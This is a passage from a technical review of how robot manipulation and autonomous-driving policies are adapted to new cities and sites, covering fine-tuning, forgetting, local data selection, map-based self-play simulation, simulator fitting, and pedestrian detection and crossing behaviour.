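With a LoRA adapter, the same averaging only requires the engineer to multiply the adapter's update AB by α, because (1 − α)W + α(W + AB) = W + αAB. Yadav and colleagues used LoRA only as a comparison, so they provide no evidence on how well this scaling works.

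They also say that they don't fully understand why averaging helps. It helped more when the general policy had been trained on more data, which makes sense if averaging gives the tuned policy some of the general policy's skills. This is a reason to be cautious about averaging when a local rule contradicts the general data. Wiping a whiteboard was an additional skill for the arm, but a driving policy from Boston would have to switch from keeping right to keeping left in Singapore, and a policy halfway between the two could be worse than either.

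### How much old data prevents forgetting

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how much general data a developer has to mix in. The researchers trained two general policies, π0 and GR00T N1.5, on sets of ten simulated tasks, one task at a time. They measured forgetting as the average drop in success rate on a task between when the policy had just learned it and after it had trained on later tasks.

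When each round of training used only the new task's data, π0 lost an average of 70 percentage points on one set of tasks and GR00T lost 75. When the researchers mixed in 20% of the data from every earlier task, the losses on the same set were effectively zero (−0.7 and 0.4 points). With 2% of the old data, the average loss across all sets was roughly 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for smaller policies trained from scratch. With 0.2%, every policy forgot nearly everything.

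Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks requires no old data, but it was far less effective. On the same set of tasks, π0 still lost 61 points and GR00T lost 77.

A few steps of fine-tuning on an old task restored the lost skill, which suggests that the network still held most of what it needed. This is useful when a robot arm's owner notices that it can no longer stack bowls, but on a street the first sign of a forgotten skill may be an accident. The tasks were also short, simulated and fairly similar to one another, so 20% is only a starting point for a driving developer.

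A robot that keeps its old skills may still lose its general understanding of images. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-VL, a general image-and-text model, only on robot data. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score near zero probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary image questions did not prevent the decline.

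This result seems to conflict with the success of mixing in the ten-task experiments, but those experiments tested whether a robot could still do its earlier jobs, with data from those jobs in the mix, while this study tested whether a model could still answer questions, which a robot may never have to do. The loss would matter for a delivery robot if it relies on that broader knowledge to understand, for example, a handwritten "wet cement" sign.

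Mixing also requires access to the general data, and a company that licenses a policy may have only the weights. Such a company can still use averaging, which needs only the weights from before and after tuning, or it can collect its own general dataset.

### Fitting π0.5 to a robot arm in Tartu

Skrodelis's master's thesis at the University of Tartu shows how much work fine-tuning can be for someone outside the company that made the policy. Skrodelis adapted the public version of π0.5 to pick up and move objects on a table with a UR5e, a widely used robot arm. The policy failed on this arm without further training, even though the training data for π0, the previous version, had included UR5e arms. Skrodelis got a working policy only after training 87 checkpoints on datasets of up to 50 demonstrations.

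In conditions that matched the demonstrations, this policy averaged 80% task progress, a measure that gives credit for partial completion. Skrodelis also tested it in 17 changed conditions, which varied factors such as the camera position, the colour and height of the table, the clutter, the objects and the wording of the instruction. Average progress fell to 40%, all of it from partial completion, as the policy did not finish the task in any of these trials. It coped with a different gripper but was poor at following instructions, and moving the wrist camera hurt its performance more than moving the shoulder camera.

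The results depended heavily on how many demonstrations Skrodelis used and which ones, and they were best with only ten. This is evidence against assuming that a policy which fails after fine-tuning simply needs more data. It doesn't show that ten demonstrations are generally better than 50, because the extra ones may have shown inconsistent ways of doing the job, and with so many checkpoints some of the difference could be luck.

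Some of the trouble came from the settings. π0.5 predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot performs the first few before the model predicts a new sequence. Performance was sensitive to how many actions the robot performed each time. Performing fewer lets the robot react sooner but requires running the network more often. The scaling of the sensor readings, the order of the joints and the assignment of cameras also have to match those used in the original training. A mismatch in any of these can make it look as if the policy hasn't learned its task, so it makes sense to check them before having operators record more data.

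The thesis covers one arm and one type of task, and the robot, cameras and room all changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the new place. Physical Intelligence's own tests of π0.5 in unfamiliar homes went much better, but they used robots like those in its training data. This suggests that new hardware may cause more trouble than a new room. A developer taking a familiar robot to a new town would probably need less work than the 87 checkpoints suggest, but the gap between 80% and 40% is a more relevant warning.

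The earlier studies that Skrodelis reviews show a similar pattern. In three of four zero-shot tests, general policies never succeeded on an unfamiliar robot. In the fourth, a policy already tuned to the same type of arm averaged 42% progress. In other tests, success rates after fine-tuning ranged from about 50% to 100%. Fine-tuning is clearly worth doing in these cases, but many studies test such policies in conditions close to the training data, where overfitting doesn't show.

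### Wayve in the United States and Japan

In March 2025, Wayve announced that its driving model was approaching its UK level of performance on American roads after training on an extra 500 hours of US data, which the company had collected over eight weeks. According to the press release, published in Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, the model learned, among other things, to turn right on a red light, merge onto freeways and turn left across oncoming traffic.

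EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives more of the company's figures. The model performed poorly in the US under zero-shot transfer, improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data, and reached a 40-fold improvement after another 400. It is unclear whether the 40-fold figure is relative to the original score or the score at 100 hours. If it is relative to the original, the additional 400 hours brought an eightfold gain, with no sign yet that more local data had stopped helping.

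None of this shows how well the car drove, because Wayve has not published the scores behind the multiples. If "performance" means the distance between interventions, a 40-fold gain could take a car from one kilometre to 40 or from 100 to 4,000. EV Magazine mentions pass rates on particular manoeuvres and training-loss curves, but loss is an open-loop score, so it is a poor guide to how well a car drives.

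Wayve's rides with Uber in London were still supervised when they launched this September (Wayve, 2026), so matching the UK benchmark from early 2025 also meant only matching a system that needed a person ready to take over.

Wayve also claims that training on combined data from the UK, the US and Germany produced better driving in each country than training on that country's data alone. This claim is easier to believe because Naeinian and colleagues' simulated tests in Pittsburgh and Singapore support it.

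Wayve also claims that its model did three times as well on arrival in Germany as it had on arrival in the US, and credits the more varied training data. That may be right, but Germany could also have been an easier move for a model that had already learned both British roads and driving on the right. A fair test would also test the older, UK-only model in Germany.

In the Japanese results, which came that October, EVMagz reports that performance doubled within a month with 1% local data, and that within three months Wayve had a global model with 2% Japanese data. The claimed gains after further optimisation were up to 275% in Japan, 210% in the US, 190% in Germany and 150% in the UK. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) adds that the doubling was on the company's internal metric. The size of the whole dataset isn't given, so 1% could be a hundred hours or many thousands.

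The gains outside Japan make the Japanese figure harder to interpret. A 2% share of Japanese data can hardly explain why a car drives two and a half times as well in Britain, so Wayve must have improved other things during the same period. Those improvements presumably helped in Japan too. If they helped there as much as in Britain, only a factor of 3.75/2.5 = 1.5 would be attributable to the Japanese data. This calculation is rough because the figures are all "up to", but it shows why a gain after adding local data may not all be due to that data. To measure the effect of the Japanese recordings, Wayve would have to train the same model with and without them.

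Wayve's approach in Japan is also hard to classify as either local calibration or pooling. Wayve added the local data to a general policy instead of keeping a separate Japanese one, which amounts to a mixed loss with a equal to 0.02. Balderton Capital's *Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform* describes a model trained on data from over 70 countries. A single model avoids a growing collection of local versions and lets each place benefit from the others' data, but any update meant for Tokyo also changes how the car drives in London.

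### Choosing which local data to use

Most of what a robot records in a new town is uneventful, so 500 hours of local driving may contain only a few hours that are useful for training the policy. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, try to find the useful part by looking for where the policy is uncertain. They worked with two driving networks, VAD and SparseDrive, and moved each between Boston and Singapore.

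RoCA adds a set of learned reference scenes to the network, each paired with a path from real human driving. When a new scene comes in, a Gaussian process, which is a statistical method for predicting from similar examples, combines the paths of the reference scenes that resemble it. It also produces a variance, a measure of how unsure the prediction is:

σ² = k(e, e) − k(e, B) · k(B, B)⁻¹ · k(B, e) + noise

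Here e is the network's internal description of the new scene, B is the group of reference scenes that fits it best, and k measures similarity. The first term is the uncertainty before any comparison, and the second is how much the reference scenes reduce it. Suppose there is only one reference scene and every scene has a similarity of 1 with itself. A new scene with a similarity of 0.9 to the reference has a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 plus noise, while one with a similarity of 0.2 has a variance of 0.96 plus noise. The engineers train on the local recordings with the highest variance.

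Yasarla and colleagues compared this with picking recordings at random. The table shows SparseDrive's average error in metres over three-second paths in Singapore after training in Boston. The error was 0.904 metres without any Singapore training data.

| Training method | How recordings were picked | 5% of local data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | At random | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.823 |
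| Ordinary fine-tuning | By uncertainty | 0.828 | 0.815 | 0.793 |
| RoCA | At random | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.633 |
| RoCA | By uncertainty | 0.673 | 0.604 | 0.561 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the most uncertain 5% of the recordings worked about as well as on a random 15%. The training method made a bigger difference. RoCA's version of fine-tuning also pulls the network towards the Gaussian process's predictions, and with a random 5% it did better than ordinary fine-tuning with the best-chosen 15%. With all the Singapore data, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.544 and RoCA's version reduced it to 0.492.

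The value of local data also depended on the network. Ordinary fine-tuning on all of the local data cut SparseDrive's path error in Singapore by 40% but VAD's by only 4%. VAD's collision rate still fell from 0.43% to 0.26%, so judging by path error alone would have understated how much the data helped.

Recordings can be useful even without the human driver's path. In another version of the experiment, Yasarla and colleagues used only camera images from the target city and trained the network on the Gaussian process's predictions. SparseDrive's error in Singapore fell to 0.711 metres. This could save work for developers who have local video but haven't extracted the drivers' paths from it.

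These are all open-loop scores on a small dataset, so they show which recordings helped the network imitate drivers, but not which ones made it safer. The variance also depends on how much a scene resembles the reference scenes, so it can be low when a scene looks familiar but calls for a different response. A quiet two-lane road in Singapore may look much like one in Boston, and the policy could choose the wrong side of the road with little uncertainty. Engineers should add recordings of every situation where they know the local rules differ, and of every place where an operator had to take over, regardless of the variance.

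Picking only unusual scenes has a drawback, because J weights each situation by how often it occurs in the town. A robot trained mostly on roadworks and street parties might get worse at handling the ordinary pavement where it spends most of its day, so some of the data should still come from a random sample. RoCA also selects only from existing recordings. It can reduce the labelling and training, but someone still has to drive the streets first, and it can't select dangerous events that never happened during those drives.

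## Adapting in a simulation built from the local map

A simulator can produce as many dangerous situations as a developer wants, without anyone driving through the new town. Wang and colleagues, whose Boston policy did so badly in Singapore, hypothesize that the map accounts for much of the difference in how a car should drive in two cities. Detailed maps are much cheaper than recordings of local drivers. If they are right about the map, developers can train a policy in simulation for a city where nobody has recorded any driving.

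### How NOMAD works

Wang and colleagues' method, NOMAD, begins with an imitation policy trained on human driving in the source city. A program then fills pieces of the target city's map with traffic. It draws the number of moving vehicles from a distribution for that city, with a mean of about 0.45 vehicles per kilometre of lane in Singapore and 0.81 in Boston. It spaces the vehicles along the lanes, assigns them speeds that average 85% of the local limit, and gives each a goal about nine seconds' drive ahead. For Singapore, the program made eight versions of each of 3,200 map pieces, for a total of 25,600 practice scenes.

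The vehicles learn to reach their goals through self-play, in which every moving vehicle runs a copy of the same policy, so the traffic gets more competent as the policy does. Ten times a second, each copy takes in its own speed and goal, the nearby vehicles and the surrounding road, and chooses a small change in position and heading. The reward, described earlier, is 1.0 for reaching the goal and −0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. It has no terms for which side to drive on, smoothness or courtesy. All the copies' experience is used to train one network, and each training run took a billion steps and 72 GPU-hours.

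### The penalty for leaving the source policy

A policy trained only on this reward may reach its goals in ways that other drivers don't expect. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and notes that earlier researchers had countered it with a small amount of human driving data. NOMAD uses the source-city policy for the same purpose. Training maximises

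(reward objective) − λ · (average of D(π⁰ ‖ π) over the steps)

where π⁰ is the unchanged source policy, π is the policy in training, and λ is a weight. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π⁰ ‖ π) = Σ π⁰(a | o) · log [π⁰(a | o) / π(a | o)]

The sum runs over all actions and is zero if the two policies agree exactly. Suppose the Boston policy, at some point on the road, gives a 90% probability to steering right and 10% to steering left. If practice in Singapore changes this to 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. If practice reverses the preference, the divergence is 1.76, and if the probability of steering right drops to 1%, it is 3.82. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of an action the Boston policy often took approaches zero. Training averages the penalty over all the steps, so a big change at a few junctions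 adds much less to it than driving differently everywhere.

A high λ keeps the driving human-like but can stop the policy from learning the new layout, while a low λ makes the policy succeed more often but drive less realistically. Wang and colleagues used 0.08 for every pair of cities, and NOMAD still clearly beat zero-shot transfer at the other values they tried. "Human-like" here means similar to the source city's drivers, so the penalty also discourages the policy from dropping Boston habits that are wrong in Singapore.

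### Results in Singapore

Wang and colleagues took 4,000 random scenes per city from nuPlan and used 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. Each test starts from a recorded moment and lasts nine seconds, with the policy controlling every moving vehicle. Success means coming within two metres of the goal in that time. Realism is scored from 0 to 1 by how closely nine features of the simulated driving, such as speed and distance to the road edge, match the recorded human driving.

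| Policy tested in Singapore | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Boston imitation policy, zero-shot | 42.3% | 0.679 |
| Singapore imitation policy | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, best checkpoints | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Human drivers' own actions, rounded | 88.3% | 0.806 |

The NOMAD row covers the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures. Choosing among them matters little, since the most successful one scores only 0.013 lower on realism than the most realistic one. When the researchers retested the selected checkpoints on another 800 scenes, success was about the same, so the result isn't just a lucky choice of checkpoint.

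The human drivers' success rate is lower than NOMAD's because the simulator rounds people's movements to the steps the policy can take before replaying them, and the rounding makes some cars miss their goals. Without rounding, the replay succeeds every time, so NOMAD's higher rate is not evidence that it drives better than people.

The simulation continues after a collision, so a car can hit something, still reach its goal and count as a success. Failures after a car left the road fell the most, from 36.0% of episodes to 0.9%. Failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Most of the remaining failures were cars that ran out of time.

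The realism score rose for a similar reason. Its map-related part rose from about 0.55 to over 0.87 during training, but the part covering speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. The adapted cars therefore kept to Singapore's lanes much better but moved less like human drivers, which could matter to anyone trying to predict the cars' movements.

### Which ingredients mattered

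To test whether the local map was necessary, Wang and colleagues gave the Boston policy the same kind of training in Boston and then evaluated it in Singapore. It did better than zero-shot transfer but much worse than NOMAD. They also trained a policy from scratch on the Singapore map, without any human driving to start from or stay close to. This policy reached its goal about 99% of the time, but its realism levelled off at 0.65–0.70.

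For a third comparison, a policy was trained with 3,200 Singapore scenes of human driving, used both for imitation and as extra starting scenes for self-play. It did only modestly better than NOMAD, so in this test, practice on the map provided most of the benefit that developers would normally get from local demonstrations.

Driving on the other side of the road explained little of the Boston policy's failures in Singapore. Mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic kept right raised the policy's success rate only from 42.3% to 44.0%. NOMAD's gains were also similar when it adapted a policy from Boston to Pittsburgh, although traffic keeps right in both cities. When it adapted a Singapore policy to Boston, success rose from 36.7% to 86.4%, and the best checkpoints adapted from Singapore to Pittsburgh reached 79–86%.

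These gains are partly due to a weak starting policy. The Boston policy succeeded in only 55.8% of scenes in Boston itself. Its success rate fell by about 13 percentage points in Singapore, and NOMAD then raised it by around 50. Much of the improvement must therefore come from practice of any kind, which teaches a policy to recover from its own mistakes. A general policy that already drives well has less to gain, and Wang and colleagues did not test one.

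Copies of a policy trained by self-play might also develop conventions that only work with each other. Mixing policies from five separate training runs made almost no difference to success or realism. When the other vehicles replayed human recordings and couldn't react, success fell, but NOMAD still did much better than zero-shot transfer.

### Practice streets and real streets

NOMAD's practice scenes had about as many vehicles as the recorded ones, but the typical distance from a vehicle to its nearest neighbour was 124 metres, compared with 27 metres in the recorded scenes. Nearly all the vehicles in the practice scenes were moving at the start, compared with about half of those in the recorded scenes. Moderate errors in traffic density had little effect on the results, but large ones reduced success. The maps don't show where people park along the kerb, so the policy had little practice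 with rows of parked cars. In tests, it sometimes crept past them too slowly to reach its goal.

The simulation also has no road users other than vehicles. Each vehicle receives the exact positions of the others, with no risk of a camera missing one, and moves exactly as commanded, whatever the road surface. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenes come from one district, so the training and test scenes share the same streets. That is fair for a method that assumes the developer has the map, but it doesn't show how the policy would drive on a street missing from the map.

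The experiment also used more local data than the method requires in principle. Wang and colleagues estimated traffic density from nuPlan's recordings and used the highest starting speed in each scene as a stand-in for the speed limit. A developer could get traffic densities and speed limits from public sources instead. The realism score is harder to replace because it compares the policy with local human drivers. A company that adapts a policy without local recordings would still need some to check whether the policy drives like local people, even if success in a simulator is good evidence of safety.

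In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) show how a small gap in the map or reward can cause bad driving. They trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a real car, and tested them in CARLA. Their map represented each traffic light as a line across the incoming lane only. In about 16% of the red-light violations they reviewed, the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and around the end of the line. The map also didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so they treated them all as yield signs, and the policy often drove through CARLA's stop signs when nobody was coming.

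On one CARLA benchmark, these policies scored 29 or 30 points out of 100, far below the 93 scored by Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system that inspired them. Some of that gap arose because Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps and the Tartu policies hadn't. Unfamiliar maps don't explain the swerve round the red light, which a NOMAD-style penalty might have discouraged because human drivers seldom do it.

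### Fitting a model of local drivers

When developers do have local recordings, they can use them to make simulated traffic behave more like the city's drivers. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues, 2024) describes AdaptiveDriver, a planner that does this. It proposes many paths for the car, simulates how nearby traffic would respond to each, and follows the one with the best score. The planner it builds on, PDM-C, assumed that every other vehicle would keep its current speed.

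AdaptiveDriver simulates the others with the Intelligent Driver Model, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) likens to adaptive cruise control because it sets a car's speed by the distance to the vehicle in front. Vasudevan and colleagues fitted the model's settings to each city by trying many combinations and keeping the one whose simulated cars stayed closest to the recorded ones. At a steady speed v, a driver in this model wants a gap of

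minimum gap + v × headway time

The last column of the table applies this formula at 10 metres per second.

| City | Minimum gap (m) | Headway time (s) | Desired gap at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6 m |
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 7 m |
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 16 m |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 17.5 m |

Vasudevan and colleagues describe Boston's drivers as following more closely than Pittsburgh's, which matches the gaps in the recordings. The fitted minimum gap is also smaller for Boston, but the fitted headway time is longer, so above 1 metre per second simulated Boston drivers aim for a larger gap than Pittsburgh ones. Several combinations of settings can probably reproduce the recorded movements about equally well, so a single fitted number is a poor description of how people drive in a city.

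With the city settings, AdaptiveDriver scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher than PDM-C in each city, on a 100-point scale, when the other cars reacted to it. That test favors the method because nuPlan also moves the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, using the same settings everywhere, so much of the gain may come from assuming that other drivers react at all. When the other cars replayed human recordings instead, the score rose in three cities and fell by 1.5 points in Pittsburgh.

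A version with 16 driving styles, which chooses one based on the last two seconds of nearby traffic, did slightly better overall than the version with one set of values per city. Its score in the reactive test also fell by at most 0.4 points when the researchers left the test city out of its training data. Wang and colleagues criticise AdaptiveDriver for needing recordings from each new city, but this result suggests that it can work without them if its training data includes enough driving styles from other cities.

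### Fitting the simulator to one robot

A simulator with the right map and traffic can still model the robot's motion incorrectly. System identification means measuring a real robot and adjusting the simulator's physical parameters until the simulated robot moves like the real one.

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, did this for walking robots. They held the robot's body still with its legs off the ground, then swung all the joints back and forth at a gradually rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds while recording their positions. They then sent the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies, each with different values for the inertia, damping, friction and position error of every joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. A robot with 12 joints has 49 of these parameters. A search program kept the values that gave the smallest average squared difference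 between real and simulated joint positions, generated new ones near them, and repeated this for 10 to 24 hours.

On ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing 53 kilograms, a policy trained without a model of the motors failed to walk forward, and a safety crane had to catch the robot. With the fitted parameters, the robot walked at about 0.85 metres per second when told to walk at 1 metre per second. About 20 seconds of recordings were enough to fit the parameters.

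As with the Boston drivers, a fitted value can be useful without being true. On another robot, the fitted inertia of one joint was about four times what the researchers expected from its motor, partly because the value also compensates for errors elsewhere in the model. They therefore tested the fit on movements and controller settings they hadn't used for fitting, and it still held. Wear, temperature and new motor software can all make the values out of date.

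These parameters mostly depend on the robot, so measuring them once would be enough for several towns. Ground friction depends on the place, and Bjelonic and colleagues didn't try to fit it. They trained the policy over a range of friction values, slopes, steps and pushes.

### Training over a range of conditions

Training over a range in this way is called domain randomisation. Let φ stand for the simulator's parameters and J(π, φ) for the policy's score with those parameters. After system identification, training maximises J(π, φ̂), where φ̂ is the best estimate of φ. Domain randomisation maximises the average of J(π, φ) over many values of φ, in the hope that the values for the real robot and its surroundings lie among them.

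Varying the simulated dynamics during training can be essential when the real dynamics are unknown. Sisask and colleagues varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10% either way, without giving the policy this information. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

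*Phys2Real* (2025) reports that policies trained this way often settle on average behaviour that gives up performance for robustness. For example, a delivery robot that can't tell dry asphalt from wet cobbles has to brake early on both. Wider ranges aren't always safer. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) notes that some variation in camera position helps a policy transfer to a real robot, but too much can prevent it.

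*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements with training over a range of parameters. The task was a simulated pendulum, and a second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real machine. A policy trained on the wrong initial guess scored −771 (scores closer to zero are better). Training over the full plausible range, which included the true values, hardly helped, scoring −749. Fitting the parameters to five trial runs raised the score to about −420, and ten runs raised it to −344, after which more data added little. Once any measurements were available, widening the range around the estimate never helped.

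This is good evidence for measuring whatever a developer can measure. It is weaker evidence against randomisation, because the pendulum had only two unknowns and the simulator used exactly the right equations. A real street has effects that the simulator leaves out and that no choice of mass or friction can add. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomising over a wider range to be more valuable there.

Developers can also combine the approaches. UWLab's *Sim2Real*, a guide for the same model of arm that Skrodelis used, starts by fitting the simulator's friction, inertia and motor delay to an eight-second recording of the real arm. Training then moves gradually from a frictionless simulated arm to the fitted one, while widening the range around the fitted values. The guide builds on a method from *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek et al.,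 2026). Policies trained in simulation with that method assembled objects with a real arm, though far from perfectly, without any real demonstrations.

A simulation can also use either the local map or many different maps. NOMAD keeps the local layout and varies the traffic. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) varies the layout too, training policies by self-play on real maps from many places with randomly generated road users, signals and roadworks. These policies transferred zero-shot between cities and learned to drive on the left without being told to, although the maps include places with left-hand traffic. Wang and colleagues compared training on the target map with training on just one other city's map, so training on hundreds of maps might work just as well.

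For the delivery robot in the old town, the engineers could measure the motor delay in a workshop and take the positions of kerbs and steps from a survey. In the simulation, they would have to vary the grip of the cobbles, which changes with the rain, and the positions of bins and café tables, which change daily. A policy can also estimate some of these conditions as it moves, such as grip from wheel slip, and adjust its braking. It would then need to brake early only when the ground was slippery.

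## Adjusting to the people who live and move there

A robot can estimate the grip of wet cobbles from its own wheels, but it can't measure pedestrians as directly. When the delivery robot moves from the campus to the old town, it meets more children and older residents, and people may also respond to it differently. In the formula for J, the mix of people changes how often each situation occurs, and their responses change how it turns out.

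### Who is on the pavement

Suppose the robot has a conflict, such as an emergency stop just short of someone's legs, in 1 of every 100,000 encounters with adults and 6 of every 100,000 with children. The average number of conflicts per 100,000 encounters is then

(share of adults × 1) + (share of children × 6)

If 5% of the people the robot meets are children, the overall rate is 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25. If 40% are children, it is 0.60 + 2.40 = 3.0, more than double, with no change in the policy. These numbers are made up, but the rate rises whenever a policy does worse with one group and that group becomes more common.

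The mix also affects where engineers should put their effort. When 5% of the people are children, they account for 24% of the conflicts, so a team working through its most frequent problems would probably begin with adults. When 40% are children, they account for 80% of the conflicts, and eliminating every conflict with adults would still leave an average of 2.4. To get back to 1.25 with the adult rate unchanged, the engineers would have to cut the rate for children from 6 to about 1.6.

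The mix of people on a street can change within a day. *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design* (Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves) describes self-driving shuttle buses that kept blocking the road near a school while parents were dropping off their children. The operators changed the schedule so that service started after the morning rush. On a university campus, the paths were nearly empty during classes and busy between them. Engineers therefore need to know who is on each street at each hour.

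### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A higher conflict rate for one group can start with the detector, which finds people in camera images. Early audits found the clearest problem with children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that the best algorithms of the time did clearly worse on children than on adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, then tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. On average, the miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The overall gaps for gender and skin tone were only 1.19 and 0.44 points, though the detectors missed women significantly more often than men at night. The skin-tone figure comes from American images alone, because the European ones contained too few dark-skinned people. A test on those European images would therefore be of little use to a developer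 preparing for a town where many residents have dark skin.

More recently, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people who had their legs together, kept their arms straight or appeared side-on, which is how a car's camera usually sees someone crossing the road. Hidden legs hurt detection more than a hidden head or upper body. Detectors would therefore probably miss more people on a street where café tables and parked cars hide their legs, even if the residents were the same.

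At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector Cascade R-CNN missed 8% of pedestrians, while ALFNet missed 44%. Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest gaps between groups. Engineers who find a gap at a new site should therefore try a better detector before assuming they need local data.

Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of pedestrian, including people who use mobility aids. YOLOX, the most accurate overall, scored 72.2 out of 100 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without an aid and 8.8 for people with canes. All the detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians without an aid, probably because a cane is so thin, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that YOLOX missed anyone. A robot would still brake for a person mislabelled this way, but it wouldn't allow them extra time. The pedestrians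 were graduate students acting the parts in a car park, filmed from a four-metre pole, so the scores could be quite different for real cane users and a robot's camera at knee height.

There is less evidence on predicting how older people move. *Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling* (Wang, He and Zhou, 2026) found that a model of all bike-share riders overestimated how far older riders went at each step by 4.5% and how long they stayed in one place by 8.9%. A model built only for older riders had lower errors on most measures. Trips across a city are a poor guide to how someone will walk around a robot, but a robot's predictions could easily have the same kind of error, since older people are a minority in most training data.

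### Crossing habits

Even if engineers knew the conflict rate for each group, they couldn't assume it would stay the same in a new town, because people there may cross and give way differently. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models know regional driving, includes a crossing without traffic lights. Its correct action for Britain is to slow down early, before a waiting pedestrian steps out. For China, it is to yield and be ready for people who cross late, including e-bike riders. The Indian entry describes pedestrians as having legal priority but compliance as weak, and the American entry mentions variation between cities. The researchers described these local habits but didn't measure them.

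*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) analyses a controlled comparison of pedestrians in the two countries. Sixty people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo wore headsets and walked across the same virtual road 60 times each. Cars came from both directions at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. The participants in Japan were more cautious, choosing larger gaps. A car that relied on this caution in Saarbrücken might brake too late for someone who took a smaller gap. However, 60 people are a small sample of a country, and the participants were in no danger of being hit, which may have affected how they crossed.

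Dashcam footage covers many more places, but with much less control. In *Pedestrian Planet* (2025), Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy used videos from 233 countries and territories to measure how people cross the road. Crossing speed was only weakly related to national statistics. Its correlation was −0.19 with income inequality and 0.18 with road deaths, so each would account for less than 4% of the variation. Alam and colleagues also found nearly identical crossing times in Bangladesh (3.42 seconds) and the Netherlands (3.40 seconds), despite their very different roads. A later paper from the same group, *Understanding global pedestrian behaviour in 4965 cities with dashcam videos on YouTube*, describes a dataset with 12,260 hours of footage, which may allow better comparisons between cities.

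For now, a developer has to watch people on the streets where the robot will work, including to learn their personal distance, the room they like to keep around themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier simulations of cultural differences in how pedestrians move in Iraq, Israel, England, Canada and France, but people may want a different distance from a robot than they keep from one another.

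People's responses also depend on what they think of the machine. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles in which participants started later and took longer when they crossed in front of an automated vehicle. Younger and older people were about equally receptive to it. In an online survey of 589 people in China, those with more trust in automated vehicles were more willing to cross in front of them. If trust grows as residents get used to a robot, their behaviour in its first week will be a poor guide to their behaviour a year later.

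### A simulated pedestrian that adapts to traffic

NOMAD's practice streets contained no pedestrians. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning in CARLA to train a pedestrian policy that would give developers realistic ones. Every 0.3 seconds, the simulated pedestrian chooses to stop, walk, run or step back. It has only noisy estimates of the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, and a change of action takes effect after an average delay of 0.35 seconds.

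The simulated pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the other side. It loses 120 if a vehicle hits it, 3 for coming within three metres of one, and 0.2 for each second it takes. It also loses a little for running or stepping back. It hesitates more in dense traffic and, after a long wait, accepts gaps that it refused at first. Nobody programmed either behaviour, and both match what studies have found in real pedestrians.

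Wang, Ebel and colleagues trained it on one CARLA map and then moved it to another with similar traffic.

| Setting | Crossed | Did not cross in time | Collided with a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| New map, zero-shot | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New map, after further training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

Collisions rose under zero-shot transfer, but the pedestrian also gave up less often, so the success rate does not show the rise. Further training on the new map removed about two thirds of the increase in collisions.

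The researchers then changed the traffic norms so that there were fewer vehicles, which drove more slowly and gave way much more readily. The pedestrian had few collisions in this traffic even before further training, which mainly changed how it crossed. It hesitated less, turned back less often and more often crossed all the lanes in one go, walking where it had previously run or retreated. Because the researchers made all three traffic changes at once, the experiment can't show how much of this was due to courteous driving and how much to slow, sparse traffic.

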